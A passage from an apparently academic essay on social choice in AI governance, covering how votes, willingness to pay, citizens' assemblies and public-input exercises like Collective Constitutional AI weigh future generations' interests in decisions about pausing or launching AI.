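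Goodin makes another argument that supports a narrower limit. He says one electorate may not bind later ones, because each generation has an equal claim to make its own laws. An AI system that took permanent control would end self-government for everyone born afterwards, so a majority has no more right to risk this than to abolish all future elections. The argument doesn't depend on how many people will live or how happy they will be. It also counts against a ban on AI that nobody could repeal, but not against a five-year pause, which leaves the next electorate free to choose.

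The argument that later generations would lose the chance to govern works less well against extinction, because there would be no later generations. The rights of people already alive set a stronger limit in that case. A majority may not kill a minority to obtain a medicine, and it is doubtful that it may risk the minority's lives for a chance to live longer itself. Patients could answer that a pause in AI development also uses force against them, by forbidding companies to develop the drugs they need. And since governments already allow air travel and power stations, which put unwilling people at some small risk, a right not to be put at risk would need a threshold for how much risk is acceptable, which citizens would also have to agree on.

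## How to combine preferences about the future

A country that bases decisions about AI on people's preferences has to choose whose preferences count, how to find out what those people want, and how to combine their different answers into one decision. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) calls these choices standing, measurement and aggregation. He was writing about AI systems designed to act on society's values, but a parliament or a polling firm faces the same choices. Baum argues that designers can't leave any of these choices to the AI, because it can't work out what society wants until somebody has made them.

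### The middle voter and the average

Suppose 100 voters are deciding how many future generations a law on AI should protect. Eighty have a moral horizon of 7 generations, and the other 20, who might resemble the time-impartial minority, have a horizon of 50. The median is 7, and the mean is (80 × 7 + 20 × 50)/100, or 15.6.

Majority voting tends to produce the median. If each voter prefers whichever option is closer to their own horizon, a law protecting 7 generations beats one protecting 15 by 80 votes to 20. Averaging produces 15.6 generations, which is more than twice what the 80 wanted and less than a third of what the 20 wanted.

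Suppose 80 of 100 voters want a horizon of 7 generations and 20 want 50. Under the median rule, even a very large minority can have no effect on the result. With 49 long-horizon voters the median would still be 7, and with 51 it would jump to 50. The mean gives every answer some influence, but it also rewards exaggeration. If the 20 long-horizon voters claimed to want 222 generations, the average would be exactly the 50 they want. They would gain nothing by exaggerating under the median rule. In Hauser and colleagues' resource game, median voting let restrained players overrule a greedy minority, but the same rule would let a short-sighted majority overrule a generous minority.

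Some decisions allow a compromise. If each of 100 voters could direct one hundredth of a safety budget, the 20 who want to protect distant generations could spend a fifth of it on doing so. A decision to launch a superintelligence can't be divided this way.

With three or more options, a majority may have no consistent preference. Baum illustrates this with a paradox that Condorcet described in 1785, and it could easily arise over AI. Suppose Ines would most like to launch a powerful system now, then to pause, then to ban it. Omar prefers a pause, then a ban, then a launch. Ruth wants a ban but thinks a temporary pause would only help less careful developers catch up, so she puts launching second and pausing last. Launching beats pausing, pausing beats a ban, and a ban beats launching, each by two votes to one. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the outcome. If the three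 first choose between pausing and a ban, and then put the winner against launching, they launch. If they start with launching against pausing, and then put the winner against a ban, they end up with a ban.

### Adding up willingness to pay

Economists often add up what each person would pay to get a policy or to stop it. Unlike a simple vote, this method accounts for how strongly people feel, so it can also break a deadlock like the one between Ines, Omar and Ruth. Baum quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

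Willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as on how strongly people feel. Suppose 90 people earn $50,000 a year and would each pay $1,000 for a pause in AI development, while ten people earn $1 million and would each pay $20,000 to prevent it. Everyone would give up 2% of a year's income. The pause would win a vote by 90 to 10, but lose by $200,000 to $90,000 if economists added up the money. US agencies avoid part of this problem by using the same value of a statistical life for rich and poor people. A survey of what people would pay for humanity's future would have the same problem unless the analysts adjusted the answers for income.

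Even if incomes were equal, a few people with intense concern could outweigh the rest. Shulman and Thornley imagined Americans contributing an average of $5 a year to refuges. That average could come from 20% of people who would pay $25 and 80% who would pay nothing. A $5 tax on everyone would then raise the total that people were willing to pay, but 80% would vote against it.

It is sometimes acceptable for a minority with intense preferences to win. A ramp can matter enormously to a few wheelchair users and cost everyone else very little. But intensity is hard to compare between people, and Baum points out that some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. One person may believe it is always wrong to gamble with humanity's survival, and another that it is always wrong to withhold a cure from the dying. Taken literally, both preferences are infinitely strong, and they conflict.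 A rule that caps the strength of preferences can produce a decision, but it misrepresents what both people believe.

### Counting the same interest twice

Giving future people proxies with votes creates another difficulty, because many living voters already take future people into account. Suppose that 35 of 100 citizens would vote for a pause in AI development and 65 against it if they considered only their own interests, but that 10 of the 65 switch sides out of concern for future generations. Suppose the country also has 20 proxies for future people, all of whom favour the pause.

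| What the vote includes | For the pause | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' own interests | 35 | 65 |
| Own interests and concern for future people | 45 | 55 |
| Own interests and proxies | 55 | 65 |
| Own interests, concern and proxies | 65 | 55 |

The pause passes only when the interests of future people count both through citizens who switch their votes and through proxies. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so ten switches change the margin by 20 votes, as much as the 20 proxies do. If 20 votes was the right weight for future people, the citizens who switched had already given them that weight, and adding the proxies doubled it.

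A country could reduce the number of proxies to account for citizens' own concern for the future, but officials would have to know why people voted as they did. The simplest solution is to let the proxies speak but not vote.

Dworkin's objection to counting preferences about other people rests on a similar idea. In his 1977 book *Taking Rights Seriously*, he distinguishes personal preferences, which concern what people get for themselves, from external preferences, which concern what others get. He says that counting external preferences, such as those of Ann's five friends in the earlier drug example, is double counting, and he would exclude even kind ones. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody is counted twice, because each person has only one preference.

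Dworkin's rule, applied strictly to AI, would discard most of the public's concern for the future, because a wish that strangers in 2300 live well is a preference about others. But the case for excluding such wishes is much weaker than in the drug example, because future people, unlike Ann, have no vote. If they have no proxies either, excluding citizens' concern would leave them with no weight.

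The rule would also be hard to apply. Scheffler's cancer researcher needs successors to finish a project that gives the researcher's own life meaning, so it is unclear whether the researcher's wish for humanity to survive is personal or external. An official applying the rule strictly might count that wish and ignore a much stronger one from somebody who simply wants future people to be happy.

### Which answers to use

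However a country combines preferences, the result depends on how it measures them. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses, in which yearly discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit 25 years away counts for about 4.7 times as much as the same benefit today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Some of the variation arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to their methods. An AI could therefore sacrifice the present for the future, or the future for the present, depending on which study it learned from.

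He gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire might save energy. Neither her driving nor her answers obviously reflect her real view. Similarly, Schubert and colleagues found that a person's first answer about extinction may differ from the one they give after a short reminder of humanity's possible future.

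People's considered answers seem a better guide than their first answers, at least when the subject is new to them. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Its members could have time to hear from both patients and safety researchers. But somebody would have to choose the speakers and briefing papers, and members who heard mostly about cures might reach a different conclusion from those who heard mostly about extinction. Baum also warns that groups can become conformist and favour their own members.

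Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, goes further. He suggested that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and "had grown up farther together", as far as their wishes would agree. This could help future generations if people neglect them mainly through ignorance or inattention. It might help less if people understand that future suffering is just as bad but still feel less about it, as in Coleman and DeSteno's experiments.

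Careful thought doesn't always lead to concern for humanity's survival, either. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum presumes that Benatar didn't want this before he studied the question. One philosopher's conclusion is little evidence of what everyone would conclude, but it shows that an idealised preference can be one that most people today would find appalling.

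People would also have no way to check the result, so they would already have to trust the AI. If an AI said that the public would support a hundred-year pause after enough reflection, asking the public wouldn't show whether it was right, because the AI is supposed to improve on the answers people actually give.

Which answers to use depends partly on what the decision procedure is for. Baum distinguishes the idea that people deserve a say in what affects them from the idea that crowds tend to find better answers. Someone who thinks people deserve a say has reason to use what they actually say, perhaps after giving them time to think. Someone who treats voting as a way to find the right answer, as Tännsjö does for decisions about future people, has more reason to use what voters would say if they were better informed.

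Any method that lets measured preferences influence decisions also gives people a reason to manipulate those preferences. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how such manipulation could bias AI systems that follow society's values. For example, a company that wanted fewer restrictions could advertise medical breakthroughs just before an assembly met.

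### Speaking for later groups

Experiments in Japan have tested whether a spokesperson for future people changes what a group decides. In 2014, researchers put students from Kochi University of Technology into groups of three, which played one after another in chains of five groups. Each group had up to ten minutes to choose one of two sums of money and agree how to share it. The first group in a chain could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum lowered both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while taking the smaller sum left them unchanged. The same rule applied throughout the chain.

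In some chains, one member of each group was told to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This person's pay still depended on their own group's choice, so speaking for later groups meant arguing against their own financial interest. Groups with a spokesperson chose the smaller, sustainable sum 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) for groups without one.

The spokesperson's own vote explains only part of the difference. About 70% of spokespeople favoured the sustainable option at the end of the discussion, as did 54% of the other members of their groups, compared with 28% of people in groups with no spokesperson. Groups with a spokesperson also talked for longer, nearly six minutes on average instead of three and a half. The spokesperson made the most difference in groups where at least one member was not generally inclined to share. When all three members were inclined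 to share, about half the groups chose the sustainable option with or without a spokesperson.

These results are encouraging but fragile. There were only 12 chains, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions weren't fully independent. The researchers note that Japanese students may have felt unusual pressure to do what their professors asked. Participants could also see later players in the waiting room, whereas people today can't meet those who will live in 2300. In a later experiment with members of the public in Bangladesh, rural groups chose the sustainable option more often than urban ones, so behaviour in this game also depends on who is playing.

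A spokesperson who makes up a third of the group has far more influence than a commissioner addressing a parliament. But if spokespeople work mainly by changing what others say and think, they may not need votes, and not giving them votes would avoid the double counting. A version in which the spokesperson could talk but not vote would test this.

### What AI developers have asked the public

AI companies have begun to use public opinion when deciding how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways to give the public a say over technology, to write a "constitution", a list of principles for training an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. It admitted only people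 who had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it, because unscreened participants in earlier trials had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. The screening made the answers more usable, but excluded people whom AI may affect just as much.

Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the organisers had removed duplicates and unsuitable entries. Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Each statement received a score equal to

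G = p₁ × p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the estimated shares of the two groups who agree with it. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution. The researchers arrived at this cut-off by keeping the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

Multiplying the shares protects small groups from the majority. Suppose the two groups were the 80 voters with short horizons and the 20 with long ones, and 95% of the short-horizon group but only 10% of the long-horizon group agreed that AI should put people alive today first. The statement would have 78% support overall but would score only 0.095 and fail. If all of the long-horizon group and 30% of the short-horizon group agreed with an opposing statement, that AI should give people in the year 3000 equal weight, it would score 0.3 and also fail.

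A rule like this selects principles that almost everybody accepts and leaves out the conflicts that a society most needs to settle. For example, in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), one statement was that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution does not settle which should come first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts even between the principles that passed.

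None of the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) mentions future generations, although one favours responses less likely to threaten or eradicate humanity. Anthropic's staff had gone a little further in their own list of 58 principles, which favoured whichever response was "less risky for humanity in the long run". The public constitution isn't good evidence that people don't care about the future, because none of the organisers' 21 example statements mentioned future people, and participants thinking about a chatbot had little reason to bring them up.

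OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with those rankings about 80% of the time. Researchers and AI models turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

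The same project also asked participants to rate criteria for a good response from −10 to 10. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (*CoVal*, 2026) averaged these ratings, which gives strong feelings extra influence. If 12 people rated a criterion −1 and three rated it +10, the average would be +1.2, so it would count as something the model should do even though four in five people would rather it didn't. For a shorter version, they kept up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that didn't conflict. They acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. The prompts came from 12 principles in the Model Spec, such as fairness, empathy and expressing uncertainty, none of which concerns duties to later generations.

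Companies also commonly train models on people's comparisons between pairs of responses. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, argues that when people disagree, developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into group decisions. For example, suppose an official asks an AI for advice, and it could recommend speeding up AI development, recommend pausing it, or give a clumsier version of the advice to pause. Sixty of 100 people rank the responses in that order. The other 40 rank the better version of the advice to pause first, the clumsy version second and speeding up last.

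A majority prefers speeding up to either alternative. But if every person compares every pair, speeding up wins 120 comparisons (60 against each rival), while the good advice to pause wins 140 (40 against speeding up and 100 against the clumsy version). When each pair is compared equally often, the standard statistical model for such data ranks responses by total wins, so it would put the good advice to pause first. Without the clumsy version, speeding up would have won. A developer could therefore change the result by adding a poor copy of one response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research on when alignment methods provably break reasonable requirements for combining preferences.

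Learning from everyday users creates another imbalance. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it on Twitter, and Baum describes how a vocal minority taught it to be obscene. A system like this gives the most weight to its most active users and none to people who never use it.

Anthropic (2026) published a much larger survey, which YouGov conducted among 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over in late 2025. Curing diseases was the most popular hope for AI, with 48% placing it in their top three. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% put prioritising safety over growth in their top three actions, and 27% included slowing development for safety. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Respondents didn't have to choose between earlier cures and slower development, and the published results include no question about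 future generations.

The companies still make those decisions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic now wants its models to have. It credits its authors, several Claude models and many other contributors, and thanks outside reviewers.

Developers could add prompts to these exercises to learn what the public wants AI to do for future people. For example, a mayor might ask an AI whether to bury toxic waste in containers that will last 100 years or pay twice as much for containers that will last 1,000. Participants could rank responses that recommend each option, first on their own and then after a discussion in which one of them speaks for future residents. The developers could then publish the result under several rules, including the median and the mean, to show how much the choice of rule matters.
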